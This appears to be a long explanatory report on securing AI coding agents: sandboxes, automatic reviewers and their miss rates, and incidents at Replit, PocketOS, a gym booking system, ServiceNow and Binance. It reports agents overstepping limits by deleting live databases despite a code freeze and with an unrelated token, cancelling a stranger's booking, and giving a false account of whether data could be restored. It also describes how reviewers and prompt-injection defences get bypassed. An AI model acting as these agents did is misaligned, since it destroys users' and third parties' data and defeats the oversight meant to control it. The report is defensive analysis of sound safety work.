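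Data can also leak through an approved site. Cowork needs access to Anthropic's servers, and an outside report showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers. The proxy allowed the upload because the address was on its approved list. As with OpenAI's package store, approving the destination also approved everything the agent could do there. Anthropic now blocks requests to its servers that carry a key other than the user's.

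### Codex: network access off by default

By default, OpenAI's Codex runs commands on a user's computer in a sandbox, where they have no network access and can write only in the current workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Codex must ask for approval before exceeding either limit. Its settings folder is read-only, which makes it harder for the agent to loosen its own limits. When Codex runs in OpenAI's cloud, a setup phase can use the network and the user's secrets. OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts work, and the agent works offline unless the user allows internet access.

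OpenAI doesn't give Codex open-ended network access inside the company either. OpenAI's internal policy allows expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

Codex shares some of Claude Code's practical problems. Its sandbox may not work inside a Docker container. In that case, OpenAI tells users to rely on the container for isolation and run Codex there with full access. A malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials.

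In April 2026 OpenAI released Auto-review, which has a second AI agent review requests to leave the sandbox. It is off by default. An August release let users turn it on when starting Codex, without editing a settings file, and removed an older "full auto" option (*Codex CLI v0.147.0*, 2026).

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect of automatic review with 10,000 actions from Codex use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user faced three prompts instead of 720.

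The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted. If it caught the same share in real work, and all seven denials were correct, the number of harmful requests that got through would be

7 ÷ 0.903 − 7 ≈ 0.75 per 10,000 actions.

A company whose agents take a million actions a month would then see about 75 such requests succeed. This estimate is rough, because real cases may be harder or easier to recognise than artificial ones. It also leaves out harm done inside the sandbox, which Auto-review never checks.

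### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's automatic review, called auto mode, works with or without the sandbox, so it often has more to check. *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced it in March 2026 as a preview for people who would otherwise turn off the checks, and still recommended isolated environments. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. By November it was the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, except at organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy rules, where sessions start with prompts.

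Anthropic sorts actions into three tiers:

- **Tier 1:** Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without review. So do actions that match a narrow rule the user has written. Auto mode sets aside broad rules, such as the one for all Python commands.
- **Tier 2:** Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can inspect and undo them with version control. Certain protected files are an exception.
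- **Tier 3:** Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and tasks that Claude hands to other agents.

For a tier 3 action, the review works as follows:

1. The reviewer gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it finds no problem, the action runs.
2. If the quick check flags the action, the reviewer examines the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides.
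3. If the reviewer still blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way.
4. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and the user gets approval prompts again.

If the reviewer returns no verdict, Claude Code doesn't run the action, which follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

Anthropic has loosened the fourth step for runs with nobody present to answer a prompt. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the limit. According to Anthropic's November documentation, Claude Code now refuses the action and lets Claude continue. This keeps a few mistaken blocks from ending a long job, but it lets an agent keep looking for a way past the reviewer with no person to stop it.

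The reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the actions Claude has proposed. It doesn't receive Claude's explanations, because Claude might persuade it to make a bad decision, for instance by asserting that the user had already agreed. It also doesn't receive the results of Claude's actions, because they could contain prompt injections.

When Anthropic tested adding Claude's messages and the results of its actions to what the reviewer received, the reviewer did worse on real cases of overreach. A reviewer that received only the actions missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. The chosen design gives the reviewer the user's messages and Claude's actions, but not the results. If Claude cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the reviewer can't tell whether Claude looked it up or made it up.

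OpenAI made a different choice, as OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains:

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Status | Default for interactive sessions | Off unless the user chooses it |
| Actions reviewed | Most actions except reading and project edits | Requests that would otherwise need a person's approval |
| Agent's visible messages | Withheld | Included |
| Results of earlier actions | Withheld | Included |
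| Limit on blocks | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
| At the limit | Returns to prompts, if a user is present | Ends the agent's turn |

Neither company has published a test of both designs on the same actions, so the evidence doesn't show which selection of material works better.

Much of the reviewer's work in auto mode is deciding what the user has authorised. "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a mass deletion, and "you can force-push" doesn't authorise Claude to overwrite a shared branch the user hasn't named. Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push", but Claude Code can lose these when it compresses a long conversation to save space, so a permanent limit needs a written rule that forbids the action.

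When the sandbox and auto mode run together, Claude lists the sites each command needs to reach. The reviewer checks the list along with the command, and if it approves them, it grants access to those sites for that command only. This is much closer to least privilege than a standing rule for Python.

### What the reviewer misses

In March, Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees and 52 real actions in which Claude had overreached. The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions (about 40) and missed 17% of the overreaching ones (about nine). With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from roughly 9% to 30% at 95% confidence. All 52 were actions that an employee had refused or somebody had later flagged, so the test didn't include harm that nobody noticed.

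The slower second check accounts for much of the 17% miss rate. The quick check alone missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions, but it blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones, about 850 compared with 40 when both checks were used. Anthropic accepted more missed dangers to interrupt users far less often. A stricter reviewer might have led more users to switch it off, given how they had responded to interruptions before.

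In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave Claude Code 128 requests such as "clean up my stale job for ticket 4812", with other people's jobs listed under similar names. Auto mode allowed 115 of Claude's 142 unsafe actions (81%). It allowed 51 of these without review because they were edits to files in the project folder. The reviewer allowed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions it checked (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 safe ones.

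Ji and colleagues say that their 81% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they chose requests in which the permitted and forbidden targets were close neighbours. The setup also inflated the number of unreviewed edits. When the usual command was missing, Claude could "delete" an item by editing a project file that listed it, and few real systems keep live records in such a file. But those edits don't explain the 70.3%, which covers only actions that reached the reviewer. Auto mode is likely to let many mistakes through when requests are vague.

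A command can also do something that its text doesn't reveal. The command `make clean` runs whatever steps a project's build file lists under "clean", so it may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested such cases in *Shall We Approve?* by hiding destructive steps inside a project's own tools. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks under auto mode, compared with 71.6% when every command ran unchecked. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the rates were 14.8% under auto mode and 19.7% without checks.

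These comparisons are imperfect because the unchecked agent ran in different surrounding software, and Wu and colleagues used an OpenAI model as the reviewer in place of Anthropic's. In their other, cleaner comparison, they kept Claude Code, the agent's model and the reviewer's model the same, but first ran each command in a disposable copy of the workspace and showed the reviewer what had changed. Harm on the hidden-step tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. The method works only for changes the system can undo, so the trial run had no network connection. Emails and payments can't be tested this way unless the service on the other end is simulated.

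Since March, Anthropic has improved its own reviewer by giving it more information, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. It made these changes after Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions, and the reviewer's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never seen some of the attacks, so the improvement wasn't only memorisation. No prompt injection attack succeeded in a test Anthropic commissioned, but *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes a researcher's later attacks that succeeded in most of a small number of runs.

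### The August study of 1,053 testers

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared its automatic reviewer with people. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Anthropic gave the same commands to the reviewer.

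The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while testers refused six that the reviewer allowed. The remaining numbers follow from those:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
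| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the user and the automatic reviewer, 110 would still have been wrongly approved, compared with 116 for the reviewer alone. Adding the user's approval would have required a prompt for every action and prevented about 5% of the reviewer's misses.

The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed. If they had done as well on these as on the other commands, they would have refused about 16 (13.6%). Some commands were apparently hard for both people and the reviewer, so two checks of this kind together catch less than they would if their misses were independent.

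Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main problem, because testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early on. Showing people fewer prompts would not by itself make them reliable at refusing such commands.

### How far the study's result extends

Anthropic had a commercial reason to remove the prompts, since it sells the product and auto mode makes long unattended jobs practical. The gap is probably too large for bias to explain all of it. A bigger concern is that the testers may not have resembled users, because they worked in somebody else's test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. A developer whose company's database is at stake may read more carefully, and the study can't show by how much.

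Anthropic doesn't report how many different dangerous commands it used. If there were only a few, the reviewer was largely making the same decisions repeatedly, and the 89% is less certain than it would normally be with a sample of 1,053. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the reviewer would have blocked in the same sessions. Given the 0.4% from March, the number would probably be low for ordinary work.

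Records of real use also showed less serious harm with auto mode. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, at the level of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These users were responsible for their own systems, which answers part of the objection to the study. But they also chose their mode, and if they kept manual approval for their riskiest work, those sessions would contain more harm even if both methods worked equally well.

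In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary with the same title as Anthropic's post, Willison (2026) accepts that automatic review is better than constant prompts. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and asks for more independent confirmation. He prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could cause harm.

The evidence supports replacing routine prompts with automatic review for everyday coding, particularly for the quarter of sessions that start with the checks turned off. It doesn't support removing the sandbox, because automatic review doesn't reduce what the agent can reach. Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer of defence inside a sandbox and "not a substitute for one".

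Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, although people in one study caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The advice can be consistent with that result if an engineer reviewing one important change on a system she knows does much better than a tester facing a stream of prompts. That is plausible, but Anthropic hasn't measured it. A team that doesn't want to rely on that assumption can keep the production credential away from the agent, let the agent prepare the change on a copy, and have an engineer apply it.

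## Databases deleted by coding agents at Replit and PocketOS

A team can keep an agent away from live data only if the team knows which credentials and connections give access to it. Two small companies learned that they didn't know this only after agents had deleted their data. In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a platform for building apps by describing them in plain language, deleted the live database of SaaStr, which runs a community for software entrepreneurs. In April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Neither case involved an attacker, and nobody had asked either agent to delete anything.

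### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS's customers use its software for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes what happened on a Friday afternoon while Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, did routine work in staging, the company's test environment:

1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
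3. It looked for a token that would let it do so, and found one in a file unrelated to its task.
4. It sent a single delete command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service.
5. Railway deleted the volume immediately. The volume held the production database, and its backups disappeared with it.

The deletion took nine seconds. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He didn't know it could also delete volumes, and he says Railway gave no warning of this when he created it.

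The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS Production Database Was Reportedly Deleted by Cursor AI Agent* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026, which fits Crane's account. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written summary, puts the outage at 30 hours, but Crane gives that figure as the time he had waited for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data. By then PocketOS was running again on a three-month-old backup, so the full outage was probably shorter.

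Because three months of data were missing, the rental firms had no record of the people who arrived on Saturday morning to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway later recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a message from Crane, dated 27 April, reporting the recovery. Abdelwahab's reply for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the customer has all its data back. PocketOS was therefore without its recent records for two to three days. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

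### A code freeze at Replit

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, had spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent. Fortune (2025) reports that he had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning the agent was to change nothing. According to SaaStr, he had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. The agent then deleted the records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

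The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and SaaStr says Replit had no way to enforce one. SaaStr also hadn't realised that the test and live versions of its app shared a database. Any command the agent ran while building the app could therefore change live data.

Afterwards the agent told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back to an earlier state. He tried anyway and recovered the data.

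Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised separate test and live databases, easier restoration and a mode in which the agent can only plan. By 1 August, Replit (2025) had also given the agent access to the product's documentation. The rules that Replit now publishes go much further than an instruction:

- The agent can't modify the live database. It reads from a copy that doesn't accept changes.
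- Changes the agent makes to the structure of the test database reach the live one only when the user publishes the app.
- Before publication, Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try them on a copy of the live system, and waits for approval.
- If a user removes a whole live database, Replit can restore it for seven days.

These rules would have prevented SaaStr's loss, but they leave gaps. If a user renames a column and doesn't confirm the renaming when publishing, Replit drops the column's data. Replit's restriction also covers only the databases it manages, and an app can use an outside database through a credential the user has stored. The separation took time too, and some copied apps shared a database with the original app until Replit shut those databases down in June 2026.

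### Which limits would have saved PocketOS's data

Several limits were missing at PocketOS, and most of them would have been enough alone:

| Limit | What PocketOS had | Likely result of adding only this limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A token that can only change domains | A token for everything in the account | No deletion |
| No stored secrets within the agent's reach | A token in an unrelated file | No deletion, if the agent found no other credential |
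| Full separation of test and production | A test environment, but a token that worked in both | No deletion |
| Delayed deletion | Immediate deletion through the API | A short interruption |
| Recent backups held elsewhere | A three-month-old backup, and Railway copies Crane didn't know about | A short outage and the loss of a day's bookings or less |
| Approval for irreversible actions | No confirmation step at Railway | No deletion, if the person noticed the danger |

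Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offers tokens for a single project or environment, but concedes that the process didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be right, because Railway's narrower tokens are restricted to particular projects or environments, and Crane needed one restricted to particular actions. A token for PocketOS's production environment might still have been enough to change the domains there and delete the database.

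Removing stored secrets works only if the owner finds all of them, and Crane saw no reason to remove this one because he thought it was harmless. A sandbox that blocks unrelated files is more dependable. A sandbox with no network access, the default in OpenAI's Codex, would also have stopped the request, unless the user had approved Railway's address for the work in staging.

PocketOS had a staging environment, but the token the agent used also worked in production. The agent later wrote that it hadn't checked whether the two environments shared a storage volume. If they did, a token limited to staging could still have deleted the live data, so full separation requires separate storage as well as separate credentials.

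**Delayed deletion.** Railway already waited 48 hours before carrying out deletions requested through its dashboard, but it carried out API deletions immediately. This had surprised at least one other customer, whose volume was deleted on 13 April. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's forum about that deletion, a Railway employee explains that API deletions are immediate and permanent, as the documentation said. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, so he would have had ample time to cancel it if the 48-hour delay had applied.

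Railway now applies the delay to API deletions and to the backups. The support thread *Detached volumes can't be deleted* shows that by August it was also emailing customers a link to cancel the deletion. The user who started the thread, meirelon, had seen the volume still listed, assumed that the deletion had failed and kept repeating it. An agent could make the same mistake and look for a more forceful command. A delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. If an agent deletes a rarely used database on a Friday evening, the deletion becomes final on Sunday evening.

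Crane says that Railway stored a volume's backups inside the volume. Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable. He doesn't make clear which copy Railway restored. Crane went more than 30 hours without knowing whether a usable copy existed, and his customers spent that time rebuilding their records by hand. A backup shortens an outage only if the owner knows about it and can restore it quickly, and if no credential that can delete the original can also delete the backup.

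**Approval.** Crane wants Railway to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete alone. His examples include typing the volume's name and approving by text message. An agent can look up a name and type it. Of these two, only the text message meets his test, provided the agent can't read the phone's messages. The person approving also has to understand the request. The agent's command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. In Anthropic's study, most testers approved a dangerous command. A rare message that names the production database would probably get more attention than another prompt in a coding session. But requiring approval would delay the automated scripts that, as Abdelwahab points out, rely on Railway's API to carry out commands without asking.

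Delays and backups don't require anyone to predict how an agent might delete something. They would also have protected PocketOS against a faulty script or a tired employee. But they protect only against destruction, and a backup would not have helped if the agent had sent the customer records to a stranger.

### Instructions and confessions

SaaStr's case shows most clearly that a written instruction does not restrict what an agent is able to do. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing, but it still had the access it needed to delete the database, and it did so.

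PocketOS's case is weaker evidence on this point than Crane suggests when he writes that the agent broke explicit safety rules. The main rule the agent quoted forbids destructive commands in git, the system programmers use to track versions of their code. Deleting a storage volume is worse, but it isn't a git command. The agent also quoted a rule against guessing, which is too general to block any particular action. Written rules can fail because the agent disregards them or because their author didn't foresee the situation, and a narrower token would have prevented the deletion either way.

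Both agents produced what the press called confessions. When Crane asked Cursor's agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had "violated every principle" it was given. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked". Tom's Hardware reports that Replit's agent rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100 when asked to score its own conduct.

These statements are poor evidence of why the agents acted. When asked to explain an action, a language model generates text that fits the conversation, which by then includes the command, the damage and the owner's angry messages. The explanation may be accurate, but it would sound equally convincing if it weren't. Replit's agent was wrong about whether Lemkin could restore his data, which is much easier to check than why an agent acted.

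SaaStr describes that false statement as a lie and an attempt to conceal the deletion, but according to TechTarget, Masad said that the agent didn't have access to the right internal documentation. Missing information is enough to explain the error, and nothing in the published accounts requires assuming that the agent meant to deceive anyone.

The parts of an agent's confession that people can check are more useful than the rest. Crane says the rules the agent quoted are consistent with Cursor's published instructions and his own project's rules. The command shows which volume the agent deleted and what kind of access it used. An owner should ask the hosting company, not the agent, whether the data can be recovered. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claims.

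Two incidents can't show how often agents ignore instructions or misuse credentials. Vanlightly, an engineer, describes another from the same month as SaaStr's, in which Google's coding agent Gemini CLI deleted a user's files. But public collections of incidents don't provide a rate either. The OECD's monitor gathers cases automatically from news reports, and the AI Incident Database also depends largely on press coverage. They miss deletions that companies keep quiet, and they don't count the tasks that agents finish without damage.

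### Model, tool, platform or customer

Opus 4.6 made a bad choice, since deleting storage is a strange way to fix a credential problem. The remedy for that is a better model, but Crane points out that he was already using what was then Anthropic's flagship. Newer models may make this mistake less often, though a company of PocketOS's size has no practical way to confirm that the rate is low enough.

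Crane also blames Cursor, which advertises guardrails that can stop destructive commands. He cites an earlier case in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and Cursor's agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. If the toolmaker is responsible, it should check each command before running it, for instance by automatic review. Cursor is well placed to do this, but it can't know what every outside service will do with a command. Crane doesn't say whether he had allowed Cursor to run commands without asking him, so it is hard to judge how much Cursor was at fault.

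Railway accepts part of the blame. Abdelwahab admits that the API lacked the dashboard's delay and that the token had more access than the work required. He also argues that the API treated the agent's request like any other authenticated request. That is true, and it is why the platform is the best place for a fix. A delay at Railway protects every customer, whether an agent, a script or a person sends the command.

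He is less convincing when he writes that Railway's newer connection for agents makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". The connection gives agents short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. The fixed set limits what an agent can do, but the agent can still misuse any tool in it.

Others blame the customer. In the forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, started by sungkhum, one user writes that people should be fine if they don't keep a production key "in a random file like this guy did". Crane's own usable backup was also three months old. Customers should check their stored keys, but checking the token would not have revealed the danger to Crane, because Railway didn't show him what it could do. SaaStr similarly didn't know that its test and live apps shared a database.

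The platforms were the most open to criticism, because each had let ordinary users give an agent the power to destroy live data without realising it. Each removed much of that risk soon afterwards, but customers can't wait for every platform to do the same. Of the protections discussed here, only a recent backup held at another company doesn't depend on the platform, the toolmaker or the model.

### A stranger removed from a waiting list

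SaaStr and PocketOS had chosen to use an agent, but agents can also harm people who have not. In August 2026, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber agency published a notice about a man who had asked his AI assistant to book gym classes (ASD, 2026). The assistant reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed, then removed another customer from a waiting list to move the man up, and could not put that customer back.

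Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) explains that the booking system had no check to stop one user from cancelling another's reservation. AI Incident Database's *Andrew Bird* dates the incident to 30 April, six days after the PocketOS deletion, and reports that this agent, too, ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The details are less certain than in the PocketOS case, where the hosting company confirmed what happened. ASD relies on a report by ABC News and doesn't describe an investigation of its own.

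Several of the limits that would have saved PocketOS would not have helped in the gym case. The man could not have kept a backup of the gym's waiting list, and he had no reason to think his assistant could change other people's bookings. The gym's system accepted the cancellation without checking whose reservation it was, so only the service could have fixed that flaw for all its users.

ASD advises online services to scan their software for vulnerabilities and authenticate users properly. It advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information, and to review what agents do, particularly when it may affect other people. Booking a gym class looks like a low-risk task, so the advice about choosing tasks would probably not have prevented the harm. Requiring the man's approval before any action affecting someone else's booking could have prevented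 it.

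## Company agents manipulated into misuse: ServiceNow's test and the Binance theft

The agents at SaaStr and PocketOS did damage while working for their own users. Someone else can also misuse an agent's access by influencing the agent or taking over the account of a person it obeys. In 2025, employees of the software company ServiceNow demonstrated this by getting a human-resources agent to change salaries. In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, using one of its own AI tools in the process.

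### The human-resources agent at ServiceNow

*ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch* (Cross, 2026) relays the account of the test that Pat Casey, ServiceNow's chief technology officer, gave to Analytics India Magazine. ServiceNow had built the agent for routine requests, but the agent could also call a function that wrote to the compensation database. Its designers didn't intend it to use that function, but nothing prevented it, and the company's security team found a prompt that made the agent call the function.

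A program with read permission can retrieve a copy of a record, but it needs write permission to change the stored record. If an agent's credential only allows reading, the database rejects any change the agent requests, even if someone has manipulated the agent into requesting it. ServiceNow's agent could change salaries because it had write access as well as read access. Cross's summary, that an agent with read access to salaries can be manipulated into writing them, is therefore misleading.

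Casey treats agents that retrieve information as low-risk and agents that modify records as high-risk. That works for leave balances, but less well for confidential records. Once somebody notices that a salary has been changed, the company can correct it from its payroll history, but it can't take back a salary list that has leaked.

The risk also depends on whose records the agent can open. An employee who asks how much leave she has left needs only her own balance. If the agent's credential opens everybody's file, she may be able to talk the agent into revealing a colleague's. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy. The remedy is for the personnel system to check the rights of the person asking as well as the agent's, so that an employee who can't set her own pay can't do it through an agent either.

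Cross recommends giving an agent only the functions it needs from each tool. The agent would prepare pay changes, and a person would approve them. Cross also recommends repeating the adversarial tests whenever the instructions, model or tools change, since any of these can alter what the agent is able to do.

Cross doesn't report how many attempts the security team needed, which model the agent used or whether the salaries were live records. The test shows that the agent could be misused, but not how easily.

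### What is known about the AI tool at Binance

Binance published its initial findings on 3 November, five days after the theft. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*, a Reuters report on those findings, gives this sequence:

- **June:** An employee on the team that develops Binance's wallets, which store and trade its cryptocurrency, downloaded a tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance later noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had learned who worked on the team.
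- **September:** A second engineer, who was looking for a new job, downloaded malicious code after a fake interview.
- **20 October:** The attackers used that engineer's computer "plus an internal AI tool" to take control of the computers of two wallet developers.
- **29 October:** They used one developer's computer and the other's stolen credentials to start the theft.

The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, said the attackers had destroyed their tools and traces as they went. That may be one reason so little is public about the AI tool.

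Reuters' account shows that the tool played a part on 20 October, but not what the tool was, what credentials it held, or whether it was an agent. Some reports say the tool was "hijacked", which could mean two things. The attackers may have planted instructions that the tool followed, which would be prompt injection. Or they may have used the tool from the engineer's computer, under the engineer's account. In that case, better resistance to prompt injection would have made no difference, because the tool was taking instructions from what looked like an authorised user.

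Yi He, Binance's co-chief executive, said on 28 November that the company had loosened some permissions during the year's AI push, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026). According to InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026), which relays a Yahoo Finance report, she also said the theft may be connected to overly broad access granted while the company was introducing internal AI tools, but that the final technical cause was still unknown.

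The two reports don't make clear whether the AI tools or the employees had excessive permissions. EconoTimes writes about employees, and Binance's remedies mostly focus on them. The company is limiting staff to the information their jobs require, adding sandboxes on company devices and bringing in three outside security firms for audits. If a company widens its employees' access so that their AI tools work smoothly, anyone who takes over an employee's computer gets that access too.

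Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the victim's AI tool was the only new element in the attack. The rest was familiar, including the fake recruiter, the reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. "None of it required a model," he said. He calls the attack the first large incident whose public record raises the question of what attackers can do with a victim's own AI.

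Segal is an outsider whose company sells a product that detects suspicious activity in video calls, but the published sequence of events supports what he says about the familiar steps. It doesn't show how much the AI tool contributed. The attackers might have reached the two developers' computers more slowly without it, or it might have had access they couldn't have got any other way. To settle this, Binance would have to publish the tool's permissions and its activity on 20 October.

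The theft also shows how little time there is to withdraw access once someone starts misusing it. The attackers emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the currency XRP in four minutes. They were still taking other currencies nearly four hours after the first withdrawal, because suspending withdrawals didn't block every route out. About $2.85 billion was frozen, or 45% of the total.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

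Two well-known rules address permissions that are more dangerous together than apart. In June 2025 Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can follow an attacker's instructions to collect private data and send it to the attacker. He advises avoiding the combination, because no one knows how to make a model reliably ignore planted instructions.

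Meta, the company that owns Facebook, published its "Agents Rule of Two" in October 2025. Under this rule, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- It processes input that may be untrustworthy.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions, or there must be some other reliable check. Meta's rule covers more than Willison's because changing something counts, even when no data leaves. An email assistant shows the difference:

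| What the assistant can do | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | What could still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read all mail and send replies | All three present | Needs supervision | A stranger's message gets private mail sent out |
| Read, file and delete all mail, but send nothing | No way to send data out | Needs supervision | A stranger's message gets important mail deleted |
| Read all mail and write drafts that only the user can send | No way to send data out | Allowed | The user sends a misleading draft |
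| Read and answer mail from colleagues only | No untrusted content | Allowed | An attacker writes from a colleague's account |
| Answer a public enquiries address, with no private data | No private data | Allowed | The assistant makes false promises in the company's name |

The versions meant to have no way to send data out must also be unable to open web addresses, because a request to an attacker's site can carry data.

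As the last column shows, an agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. Soon after Meta's rule appeared, Willison objected that its diagram marked the pairing of untrusted input and the ability to change things as "safe", although an agent could do damage with those two alone. Meta replied that "sensitive systems" was meant to include any system that matters, so an agent without access to them could only change things in a place like a sandbox. It also replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

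The reply makes the rule consistent but harder to apply, because a team must now know every important system its agent can affect. PocketOS's founder would have got this wrong, because he thought the token in his files could only manage web domains.

Whether an agent's input should be trusted depends on what the input asks for, because a company can trust an employee to ask about leave without trusting her to set salaries. ServiceNow's agent had access to sensitive records and could change them. If only employees could write to it, a designer might have classed its input as trusted, and the Rule of Two would then have allowed it to work unsupervised. The security team's prompt would still have changed the salaries. The same would apply at Binance if the attackers used an engineer's account.

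Meta presents the rule as an addition to least privilege, and doesn't claim that it prevents an agent's own mistakes or makes up for excessive permissions. It is still a quick way to find designs that need more protection. The exception for supervised agents is its weakest part, because testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

### Attack rates in the July test

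Both rules assume that some prompt injections will succeed. If models could resist nearly all of them, the drawbacks of avoiding these combinations might outweigh the benefits. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test how well Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex resist them, using the versions available on 17 July 2026.

Trajectory Labs prepared 72 scenarios in which the agent came across planted instructions while doing a task, and ran each one 10 times. An attack succeeded if the agent took an action that would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. Anthropic published the rates, and the approximate number of successes follows from them:

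| Model and setting | Successful attacks | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, with automatic review | 0 of 720 for each model | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, with checks switched off | About 2 of 2,160, if these were the same three models | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with Codex's Auto-review | 42 of 720 | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with full access | 137 of 720 | 19.03% |

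The Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks even without automatic review, so the test provides little evidence of how much the review helped them. The drop from two successful attacks to none could be chance. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate of successful attacks fell by more than two-thirds, but the sandbox may explain part of that drop, since Auto-review is used with one and full access is not.

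Anthropic had an interest in the result, though it didn't see the scenarios in advance. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products, which left out the safeguards in the companies' browser extensions. OpenAI's model did worse on browser tasks, so the missing safeguards may have affected its results more. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the figures, so the 5.83% may no longer apply.

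Even with zero successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4% at 95% confidence, if the attempts were independent. But the test ran each of 72 scenarios ten times, so it didn't try 720 different attacks. Counting only the 72 scenarios, up to about 4% of similar scenarios might work.

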